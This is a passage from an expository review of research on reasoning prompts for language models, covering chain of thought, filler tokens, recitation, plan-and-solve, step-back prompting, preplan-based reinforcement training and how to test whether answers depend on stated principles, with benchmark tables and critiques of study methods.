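All but instruction effects require the extra text to come before the answer.

### Written steps and rows of dots

Language models are usually transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, so they do a fixed number of rounds of computation per token however hard the question is. According to the theory summarised in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), a transformer that writes no intermediate text can solve only problems that break up into parts it can work on in parallel. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, such a transformer cannot work out the order of five cups after an arbitrarily long series of shuffles, because each shuffle acts on the result of the one before. Writing down the order after every shuffle removes this limit, since the model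 reads each result back in and starts the next step with all its layers available.

Filler, such as a row of dots, contains no results for the model to read back. It lets the model do more computation in parallel but doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero, digit by digit and ignoring carries. With dots before the answer it reached 100% accuracy, and without them it failed. It learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions made of independent parts. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two commercial models from 2023, gained nothing from filler on ordinary test questions.

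The theory supports decomposition better than it supports stating a principle, because a subanswer such as 2P/8 is a result that the next step can use and a general law is not. Step-back prompting has shorter steps in its second call, but so does an ordinary chain of thought, which would explain why the two methods tied on GSM8K.

Some newer models do benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a small arithmetic task from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler had no effect when it came before the question instead of between the question and the answer. *Think Fast* (2026), which tested frontier models on a wider range of benchmarks, found almost no effect from filler, though repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models. Filler may therefore help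 mainly with small calculations that a model can do in parallel.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested length more directly. They sampled many solutions to each problem from 25 models, then paired a short solution with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. On MATH-500, for 13 reasoning models outside the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the longer solutions were 0.5 points less accurate. Length helped some models that don't reason by default, including Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points on GSM8K. Restating or elaborating made no difference in any group, but where longer solutions did better, the extra text tended to contain checks of the work. In a separate experiment with the numbers masked, fuller prose helped, but filler of the same length did not.

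### Recalling facts before using them

In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models recite a relevant passage from memory before answering. They compare this to a student who can't name the tenth decimal of π directly but can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the 5. With five examples in the prompt, recitation raised accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 25.8% to 28.7% for PaLM-62B and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex. The comparisons gave recitation an advantage, because it used a majority vote over 20 samples and the direct prompt did not.

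The comparison is fairer on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, because chain-of-thought prompting also had 20 votes there. PaLM-62B scored 26.5% with recitation and 23.7% with chain-of-thought prompting, and two other models also did slightly better with recitation. Each comparison used 1,024 questions, too few for any one of them to establish a difference this small. Sun and colleagues relate their method to generated-knowledge prompting, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 for commonsense questions.

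What a model recites seems to matter. On trivia questions, the model UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when its recited passage contained the answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. But a model that knows a fact is more likely both to recite it and to answer correctly, so this gap exaggerates the effect of reciting.

In a later study, *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) separated recall from computation. They asked mostly simple factual questions of models whose reasoning they could switch on or off. They then replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt.

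| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Meaningless text provided more than three quarters of the gain on both sets. Some of this may come from switching the model into its reasoning mode, but repeating the phrase worked consistently better than writing it once, so the extra tokens themselves helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

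Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to recalled facts, because they focus on whether any of up to 100 attempts is correct, and by that measure meaningless text did much worse than real reasoning. They also extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. The facts helped considerably more than dummy text of similar length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered correctly if given the other kings but named the seventh if given dummy text.

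On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of attempts with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

Textbook laws are easier to recall than obscure facts, and PaLM-2L seldom stated the wrong principle in the step-back experiments. Recalling the law could still help on such questions because the model would state it before the answer, whereas PaLM-2L stated it afterward when it answered the gas question directly.

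### Choosing a route

The best evidence for strategy choice as an explanation comes from giving weaker models plans that GPT-4 wrote without any calculations. All seven models that Qiu and colleagues tested did better on GSM8K with these plans, and the smallest gain was 4.3 points, for Qwen1.5-72B. Because the plans contained no intermediate results, the improvement must have come largely from the strategy they supplied.

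In abstraction-first prompting, though, the model has to write the plan itself. Qiu and colleagues also trained three models to do this. Llama 2 improved from 27.7% to 31.3%, but Llama 3 fell from 78.0% to 77.0% and Qwen2 from 83.9% to 82.1%. All three still beat versions trained on ordinary chains of thought, which scored 28.7%, 72.3% and 81.1% respectively. A plan can help a model that would otherwise choose badly, but the same weakness may stop it from writing a good plan. A later section describes a more direct test, which replaces the model's own general text with a placebo.

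### Exemplars with bad reasoning

If a prompt helps mainly by showing the model how to lay out an answer, its reasoning need not be correct. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by rewriting worked examples so the steps no longer made sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The rewritten solution starts with how many more the sister has, 42 − 32 = 10, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the right answer, 39.

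They ran several versions with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems.

| Reasoning in the exemplars | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid | 48.5 |
| Invalid but about the question | 39.5 |
| In a scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0 |

The researchers emphasise that invalid exemplars kept over 80% of the accuracy of valid ones, but the more relevant figure is that they kept 73% of the gain over answers alone. Validity did matter, as 134 of the 196 problems solved with only one of the two prompts were solved with valid exemplars. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) found a similar pattern on the hard tasks of BBH, where invalid exemplars came close to valid ones and beat answers alone.

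Neither result shows that a model can reason badly and still get the right answer. In the GSM8K experiment, the model's own steps were almost always valid when its final answer was correct, despite the nonsense in the prompt. The model seems to have learned the form of a solution from the exemplars and supplied the reasoning itself. The wrong version of Coulomb's law in the step-back exemplar could have been harmless for the same reason.

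### Answering first and giving reasons afterwards

Asking a model to answer before it explains separates the effect of the instruction from the other explanations, because the reasons it writes later can't affect the answer but the request for them can. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, compared the instruction "State the final answer immediately" with one that added "and justify your answer". They tested 13 models on nine benchmarks with reasoning switched off, and confirmed that the answer came first in at least 99.6% of replies.

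Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 99 of the 117 combinations. The paper reports an average relative gain of 15.6%, but some starting scores were very low. For example, Llama 3.1-8B's rise from 1.4% to 2.9% on a mathematics competition counts as a 100% gain. The average absolute gain was 2.1 percentage points, ranging from 0.2 on GSM8K to 4.3 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

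Sin and colleagues also ran three commercial models with a little reasoning before the answer. The table gives Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy.

| Test | Answer only | Answer, then reasons | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.9 | 49.9 | 95.0 |
| AMC 8 (competition mathematics) | 35.1 | 37.3 | 82.8 |
| GPQA | 38.2 | 43.6 | 57.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.7 | 59.9 | 78.1 |
| BBH | 60.9 | 70.6 | 85.4 |

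On GSM8K, asking for reasons after the answer raised the score by 1 point, while reasoning before the answer raised it by 46. On BBH, the gains were about 10 points for reasons given afterwards and 25 for reasoning beforehand. So a request for reasons can help even when the reasons come too late to affect the answer, and anyone who compares reasoning only with direct answers will attribute that help to the reasoning. But in arithmetic, the request itself explains only a small part of the improvement, and the text has to come before the answer to make much difference.

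Sin and colleagues suggest that a model computes information for later tokens while it produces the answer, so having to justify the answer afterwards shapes it. In a comparison on three models, asking for a justification worked better than asking for a statement of confidence, which worked better than asking for a summary. On GPQA the averages were 35.9%, 34.5% and 32.6%, compared with 33.7% for the answer alone. Whether an extra instruction helps evidently depends on what it asks for, though these differences are small.

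An instruction can also change how much a model reasons. When Sin and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer immediately, it left its reasoning empty on 78% of the AMC 8 problems, even with reasoning switched on. It scored 23.5%, which rose to 91.8% when they also asked for a justification. They asked for justifications rather than principles, so the equivalent test of step-back prompting would ask the model to name the principle after answering.

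### Which explanation fits which task

Shorter inferences best explain the gains on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a 2025 analysis of over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, they made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. The results of least-to-most prompting on SCAN and last-letter concatenation also fit this explanation, since each subanswer solves part of the problem.

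Good evidence supports both recall and extra computation as explanations when a model must find obscure facts in its own memory. Step-back prompting produced its largest gain on TimeQA, where the broader question led to a better search, so none of the five explanations is needed to account for that gain.

Physics and chemistry questions require both knowledge and calculation, so much of step-back prompting's gain over direct answers could come from the worked steps in its second call. If so, recall or strategy choice would only have to explain its gain over chain-of-thought prompting, and that gain was close to zero for GPT-4. The effect of other instructions is a stronger alternative explanation for plan-and-solve prompting, where most of the arithmetic gain came from instructions other than the request for a plan.

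### Knowing how to reason and knowing when

Asking a model for a principle or a plan tells it when to do something it may already be able to do. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether training for reasoning has much the same effect, by comparing reasoning models with the base models they were trained from.

Researchers used each reasoning model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its output into 5 to 15 types of step. For each type, they found a direction in the base model's internal state that made it take that kind of step. The base model then solved problems by itself, except where the two models disagreed about the next token. At those points, the reasoning model's activity determined which type of step to encourage in the base model.

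When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, this method recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems, while changing the base model's state on only 5% to 12% of tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the reasoning model's 97.2%. In the two pairs of models tested with a randomly chosen type of step, the recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. When the reasoning model had been trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the method recovered only 11% of the gap, which suggests that such training adds new kinds of step or changes existing ones.

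The base model had considerable help, since the reasoning model ran beside it throughout and determined when to take each step. But the result suggests why a short prompt could improve an older model so much without teaching it anything. It also suggests that the same prompt should add less to a model that has already learned when to take each step through reinforcement learning. A prompt such as step-back requests one kind of step before the solution begins, whereas a trained model can choose different steps as the problem requires.

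## Do these prompts still help current models?

The original experiments can't show whether these prompts help a model that has already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, because PaLM-2L, GPT-4 and the GPT-3 models were not reasoning models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that ordinary chat models have changed too. Their training data now contain many worked solutions, so they tend to reason step by step without being asked, and asking for a chain of thought may even interfere. Not every model reasons step by step reliably. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama model gives a wrong answer straight away and never corrects it, much as PaLM-2L did with the gas question.

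Several of the old benchmarks have also become too easy to show much difference between prompts. PaLM-2L scored 75.8% on GSM8K. In Wang and Zhang's experiments, the much newer Qwen3-4B scored 94.84% by majority vote when simply asked to reason step by step. It also scored 96.0% on MATH-500, so a better prompt could have added at most 4 points there.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series did no better at mathematical reasoning with worked examples in the prompt than when simply asked for a chain of thought. Least-to-most and step-back prompting both originally used worked examples, so one source of their gains may have disappeared.

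### Plan-and-solve on reasoning models

The most direct comparison on reasoning models comes from *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, which used plan-and-solve as a baseline for four Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. Both prompts in the comparison ended with "Please reason step by step", and the plan-and-solve prompt added the long PS+ instructions before it. A problem counted as solved if any of five sampled answers was right (pass@5). The table shows how many percentage points the extra instructions added.

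| Model | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.3 | −0.5 | −1.8 | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | −1.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Seven scores rose, seven fell and six stayed the same, for an average gain of 0.1 points. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so a change of 3.3 points is a single problem. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with more awkward numbers, the three larger models gained about a point, which is less than one standard error. Plan-and-solve replies used only about 2% fewer tokens on average.

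Pass@5 can miss improvements in first-attempt accuracy, though. Suppose a model solves each problem in 60% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99.0%. If a better prompt raised that rate to 70%, pass@5 would rise only to 1 − 0.3⁵ ≈ 99.8%. Planning could therefore still help someone who uses the model's first answer, and these results would barely show it.

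Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, tested the simpler request to think step by step. Reasoning models gained only marginally from it and took 20% to 80% longer to answer. Models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable. Meincke and colleagues still recommend asking such models to think step by step, especially older or smaller ones that may not reason by default.

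The pattern was similar in quantum science. In *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) tested a request for reasoning on ten non-reasoning models, using 769 questions, mostly at undergraduate level. Many of the models improved, but generally not by much, and the longer replies cost more. For reasoning models, they varied the built-in setting that controls how much a model reasons. Accuracy rose with each increase, and much of the gain came from moving from "minimal" to "low". On such models, this setting now does much of what a request for reasoning used to do.

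### Step-back prompting on plans that software can check

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared step-back and plan-and-solve prompting on tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving hospital patients between beds. The model had to write a complete list of actions, and software checked each action against a formal description of the task that the model never saw. An action that broke the rules, such as moving a block with another on top of it, made the whole plan invalid.

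In their version of step-back prompting, the model first wrote 6 to 12 constraints and invariants (facts that stay true throughout the task). In their version of plan-and-solve, it first wrote 4 to 10 subgoals. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved, and the last column shows the average number of tokens per task.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tokens |
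|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 1,500 |
| Step by step | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 4,300 |
| Plan-and-solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 2,900 |
| Step-back | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 3,000 |

Averaged over the four models, direct prompting solved 35% of the tasks, step-back 39%, plan-and-solve 45% and "Let's think step by step" 47.5%. None of the differences from direct prompting remained significant after the researchers corrected for 20 comparisons. With only 40 tasks, a difference had to reach 25 points to be significant, so the larger gains may still be real. Step-back prompting succeeded in 62 of 160 attempts, compared with 56 for direct prompting.

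Writing down the constraints barely helped the models respect them. The share of plans in which every action was allowed rose only from 42% to 43%, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite it fell from 45% to 30%. The models' main weakness was applying the rules, as it was for PaLM-2L in physics.

Even a paper from October 2026 tested step-back prompting only on older models. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning because these prompting methods were designed for such models. A limited search found no tests of the three prompts on models released in late 2026.

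### Rules that get in the way

Khan (2025) reports in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* that a detailed prompt can also make a capable model worse. Khan compared three prompts on GSM8K questions. One gave only the question, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third, called Sculpting, added strict rules, including "You must use ONLY the numbers and relationships given in the problem" and a ban on outside common sense. Sculpting resembles abstraction-first prompting only in imposing a structure on the reasoning, since it does not ask for a principle, a decomposition or a plan.

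On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-4o scored 88% with the question alone, 93% with step-by-step reasoning and 97% with the rules. GPT-5 scored 97%, 99% and 97% on the same sample. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored 96.36% with step-by-step reasoning and 94.00% with either the rules or the question alone. Khan calls this reversal the "Prompting Inversion" and describes the rules as helping GPT-4o avoid errors but constraining GPT-5. In one example, a phone is "two times older" than a one-year-old phone. With the rules, GPT-5 took this to mean three years old instead of two.

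GPT-4o solved only four more problems out of 100 with the rules, which is weak evidence that they helped. GPT-5 solved 31 fewer out of 1,317 with them, a drop of about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

But the study has other problems. Khan ran each prompt once and gives the model's name as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", a date about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Khan also reports using a temperature of 0, but *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) reports that GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1. Some worked examples are also inconsistent. In the phone problem, GPT-5's printed calculation reaches 15, but the recorded answer is 12. Another problem asks for the next term of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and gives 18 as the expected answer, although the differences of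 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to 17. The inversion is plausible, but this study alone doesn't establish it.

The effect of a rule against common sense also depends on the test. In the main method of *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, a model extracts the relevant facts from a question, then reasons from those facts without seeing the question itself. This raised Qwen3 32B's score on GSM-Hard from 70.1% to 77.0%. Some GSM-Hard problems make no sense because their numbers have been changed. In one, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner eats three, bakes with 4,933,828 and sells the rest for $2 each. Asked in the ordinary way, Qwen3 14B suspected a typo and answered $16.13. Given only the extracted facts, it calculated 2 × (16 − 3 − 4,933,828) = −9,867,630 dollars, which matches the answer key. The literal reading was marked correct, but a person with a real question would probably prefer the model to mention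 the typo.

*TopoBench* (2026) tested strategy advice and worked examples on Bridges puzzles with DeepSeek-v3.2, a reasoning model. No addition to the prompt significantly beat the basic rules and a minimal example. Accuracy on the hard puzzles tended to fall as the prompt grew longer. Among prompts with one worked example, it ranged from 28% to 42%, and the most compact example, which showed the solution without explanation, did best. The researchers suggest that prompt text takes up space the model needs for reasoning. That seems doubtful for prompts of about 140 lines, which use little of the space current models have. They also suggest that reasoning models follow their own strategy whatever advice the prompt contains, which would explain the lack of improvement but not the decline.

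### Where a written procedure still helps

Schepanowski and Ling found that a detailed prompt did help a reasoning model solve the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models could not run code or use other tools. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of 50 puzzles when given only the rules, 22% with three examples worked step by step, and 30% when the same three examples demonstrated a simple search procedure.

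The rise from 8% to 30% is 11 puzzles, or nearly three standard errors. But the model solved only four more puzzles with the search procedure than with the ordinary examples, so most of the benefit may have come from including any worked examples. The smaller GPT-5-mini also started at 8%, but both sets of examples lowered its score, and it more often gave up or asked for clarification. As with least-to-most prompting on SCAN, people had worked out the procedure in advance, so these results don't show that a model benefits from a procedure it has to devise itself.

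In *Think with Skills*, Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write its own plan before starting each task in SkillsBench. The tasks come with "skills", or instructions written by experts, which the model had to turn into pseudocode, a plan laid out like a computer program. The plan had to specify the inputs and outputs of each step, what to do if something went wrong, and how to check the result. With this prompt, the success rate rose from 35% to 45%.

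The current version of SkillsBench has 87 tasks, so the gain is probably about nine tasks, or 1.4 standard errors. Part of it may also come from the checks, which an ordinary plan would not include. Still, these tasks require more planning than a school mathematics problem, because the expert instructions are general and the model has to work out how to apply them to particular files and tools, sometimes combining several sets. Training the model on successful plans and their execution raised the success rate to 60%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62%.

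### Analysing the problem by prompt alone

Wang and Zhang tested an abstraction-first prompt as a baseline for their training method. They asked untrained models to analyse the problem, including its type, relevant concepts and likely pitfalls, then make a plan, and then solve it. The table shows the change in majority-vote accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning.

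| Model | AIME25 | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.7 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | −3.3 | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.0 | −0.7 | +2.0 | +2.8 | +0.6 |

The prompt raised 13 of the 20 scores and lowered five, with an average gain of 0.7 points. With it, Qwen3-4B solved two more problems on MATH-500 (96.0% to 96.4%) and three fewer on GSM8K (94.84% to 94.62%). Llama3.1-8B had more room for improvement and solved 14 more problems on MATH-500 (55.2% to 58.0%), but this gain is still less than one standard error. The 6.7-point change on AIME25 amounts to two problems.

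Most of the changes are positive, so the prompt may have a small real benefit. Majority voting may hide some of this benefit by removing errors that a plan might prevent. But these results give little reason to expect a large improvement from asking a current model to describe a mathematics problem before solving it.

### From prompts to training

If prompting a model to plan adds so little, the alternative is to train it to do so. Wang and Zhang describe two earlier training methods, both from 2025. In Plan-Tuning, Parmar and colleagues collected plans from large models and trained smaller ones on questions with their plans and solutions. In PTA-GRPO, Dou and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewards the quality of the plan as well as the final answer.

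GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common method of reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, eight in Wang and Zhang's experiments, and each receives a reward Rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates how far each reward is above or below the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training makes solutions with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely.

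To reduce the misunderstandings that a plan can't correct, Wang and Zhang's method adds a preplan, which names the type of problem, the useful concepts and the likely pitfalls without starting the solution. One of their examples asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A model that made a plan without a preplan chose to use the discriminant and counted 84. With a preplan, it recognised that every term has degree two, which suggests factoring:

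12x² − xy − 6y² = (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y)

The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the total is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117, the correct answer.

Wang and Zhang had large models write each part of the training examples separately. Qwen3-235B wrote a preplan from the question, then a plan from both. DeepSeek-R1 solved the problem using only the question and the plan. Qwen3-235B then arranged the solution under the plan's headings. Wang and Zhang kept only examples with a correct final answer and a preplan that passed a filter.

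The filter is there because a model asked for a preplan often begins to solve the problem. It gives one point for each of six signs of this:

- phrases such as "simplifies to" or "leads to"
- three or more equals signs
- two or more long formulas
- a number with at least three digits
- phrases such as "the answer" or "we get"
- four or more formulas of any length

The filter rejects any preplan that scores more than two points, even if the final answer is right. One rejected preplan, for an integral, already identified which special points lay inside the path of integration and described how to finish the calculation. But the filter checks only surface features, so a preplan can gain points for repeating formulas and large numbers from the question, and one that gives away the method in plain words can pass. Wang and Zhang rely on the instructions to the large model to prevent such giveaways.

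After training on these examples, the models went through 500 steps of GRPO with this reward:

R = R_out + 0.1 · R_adh + 0.3 · R_fmt − 0.1 · R_sty

R_out is 1 for a correct answer. For a wrong answer, another language model gives up to 0.5, depending on how close the approach came to a correct solution. A language model also scores R_adh, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the plan follows the preplan. A good plan that ignores the preplan gets a low score. R_fmt is 1 if the preplan, plan and solution all appear in the right order, and R_sty is the number of filter points above two.

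Following the preplan adds at most 0.1 to the reward, compared with 1 for a correct answer, but it can still strongly influence training because of how GRPO compares solutions. If all eight solutions to an easy problem are correct and in the right format, R_out and R_fmt are the same for all of them, so R differs only because of the other two terms. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these differences. On such problems, the model learns almost entirely from how well its plans follow its preplans and whether the preplans avoid calculation.

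### What the training added

The table compares majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500. "GRPO" is ordinary training on solutions, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.0 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 55.2 |
| Prompt only | 96.4 | 80.4 | 87.6 | 58.0 |
| GRPO | 96.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 59.6 |
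| PTA-GRPO | 95.8 | 81.4 | 87.8 | 60.6 |
| Plan-Tuning | 96.2 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 60.2 |
| Preplan method | 97.2 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 65.8 |

The preplan method had the best result on 39 of 40 measures across the five benchmarks, including two ties on AIME25. The exception was GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, where PTA-GRPO got two more problems right. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the preplan method raised majority-vote accuracy by 3.6 points over the untrained models, GRPO by 1.4 points, and the prompt by 0.7.

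Wang and Zhang emphasise the average advantage of 2.23 points over GRPO. Each AIME25 problem is worth 3.3 points, so five extra correct answers across the four models account for 37% of that advantage. Without AIME25, the advantage falls to 1.75 points. The consistency across the other benchmarks is better evidence than any single score. The largest gain on MATH-500 is for Llama3.1-8B, which solves 31 more problems than with GRPO and 26 more than with the best competing method.

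An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the reward, gives a less flattering picture of the newest model.

| Rewards during training | Qwen3-4B, AIME25 | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.0 | 96.0 | 55.2 |
| Outcome and format | 46.7 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| With the penalty for calculating | 53.3 | 95.6 | 64.6 |
| With the reward for following the preplan | 60.0 | 96.6 | 65.0 |
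| Full method | 63.3 | 97.2 | 65.8 |

With only the outcome and format rewards, Qwen3-4B did worse than before training, losing four problems on AIME25 and 13 on MATH-500. Most of the improvement from the other rewards, which protect the preplan and tie the plan to it, only made up for these losses, leaving a net gain of one problem on AIME25 and six on MATH-500. Perhaps the fixed format disrupted a way of reasoning that already worked well. For Llama3.1-8B, the outcome and format rewards alone produced 8.6 of the 10.6 points gained, and the other rewards added only 2.

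It is also unclear how the last two rows differ. Wang and Zhang write that each row adds one term to the row above and that the format reward is always present. If so, both rows contain all four terms. Either the description is wrong or their results differ only by chance between training runs, in which case many of the smaller gains in the ablation could also be chance.

Wang and Zhang conclude that their method's advantage over the others comes from the preplan. But their method also gives partial credit for wrong answers, while the GRPO baseline does not. A cleaner test would use the same rewards and the same large models, but train on plans without preplans. The results do show that the whole training procedure works better than the prompt. A later section covers what happens when someone replaces the preplan.

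### Tokens, calls and cheaper alternatives

Step-back prompting's second call doubled the number of tokens used in the planning experiments. Compared with direct prompting, it used roughly 40,000 extra tokens for each additional task solved, while plan-and-solve used about 14,000 and "Let's think step by step" about 22,000. These estimates are rough because the gains are uncertain, but step-back prompting was the least efficient of the three.

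Switching models was much better value than changing the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost a third less per token than GPT-4o-mini and solved 45% of the tasks when asked directly, while GPT-4o-mini solved at most 27.5% with any of the prompts.

Plan-and-solve prompting added almost no overhead on the Qwen3 reasoning models, but it also barely improved their results. Replacing the original question with a fixed list of subquestions made GPT-5.1 less accurate.

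The preplan method adds a stage without making replies longer than those of the GRPO-trained models. On MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B used an average of 2,410 tokens with the preplan method and 2,670 with GRPO, while Qwen2.5-7B used 1,470 with the preplan method and 3,020 with GRPO. PTA-GRPO used 5,850 and 9,970 tokens on the same two models. Wang and Zhang suggest that the preplan and plan keep the model from pursuing unproductive lines of reasoning. They don't give token counts for the untrained models or for the prompt, so we can't tell whether training shortened the original models' replies. The accuracy figures come from majority votes over sixteen solutions per problem, and each vote takes Llama3.1-8B about 39,000 tokens.

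Extracting the facts before reasoning can save more tokens. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Qwen3 32B used an average of 4,384 tokens per answer on MATH-500 when given the original questions and 2,309 when given facts extracted by GPT-5 mini, and it solved 99.0% of the problems in both cases. On the harder AIME problems, which contain few irrelevant details to remove, it also used fewer tokens with the extracted facts, but solved two fewer problems from 2024 and three fewer from 2025.

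## Does the answer change when the stated principle is changed?

In the step-back experiments, PaLM-2L wrote principles when asked, and they were seldom wrong, but the experiments don't show that its answers depended on them. Zheng and colleagues describe the principles as guiding the model's reasoning, but accuracy scores can't test that. After writing PV = nRT, PaLM-2L could have substituted values into the law or reasoned directly from the changes in temperature and volume, and the two replies might look much the same.

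To test this, a researcher has to change the principle the model wrote, keep the question the same, and compare the answers. A model makes causal use of a stated principle if its content affects the answer, so that changing the content changes the answer predictably. An unpredictable change is weaker evidence, because even nonsense could change the answer by confusing the model.

### Measuring dependence

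Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure how far an answer depends on a step of reasoning. If q is the question, r the original reasoning, r′ the edited reasoning and a the model's original answer, the score is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

A score of zero means the edit did not change the answer's probability, and a score of s means it made the answer eˢ times less likely. If an edit lowers the probability of "P/4" from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3 ≈ 1.1. A smaller fall, from 0.9 to 0.6, scores about 0.4, even though "P/4" is still the most likely answer.

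Swaroop and colleagues replaced each step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, reworded to match the model's style. In one version, they had the model continue from there, and in another, they kept the original later steps. In a third version, they removed the step and everything after it. The table gives the average scores for a Qwen3-8B model that they fine-tuned only for accuracy.

| Edit | GSM8K | SVAMP | StrategyQA |
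|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a step, model continues | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Replace a step, keep the later steps | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Remove the step and all later ones | 3.47 | 1.93 | 0.15 |

On GSM8K, removing the rest of the solution made the answer about 32 times less likely, while replacing one step cut its probability by less than half. The model could often ignore or repair a single bad step. Scores on StrategyQA are much lower, but its answers are only yes or no, so even an edit that lowered an answer's probability from 100% to 50% would score only log 2 ≈ 0.7.

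### Deletions, replacements and placebos

The choice of edit determines what a changed answer can show. These are some possible edits to the principle in the gas question:

| Edit | Text in place of PV = nRT | What a changed answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | Having some text there matters |
| Placebo | "Physical quantities obey general laws." | The original content helped |
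| Paraphrase | The same law in words | The wording matters, not just the meaning |
| Replacement | The Doppler effect, or a false gas law | The model can be misled by what is written |

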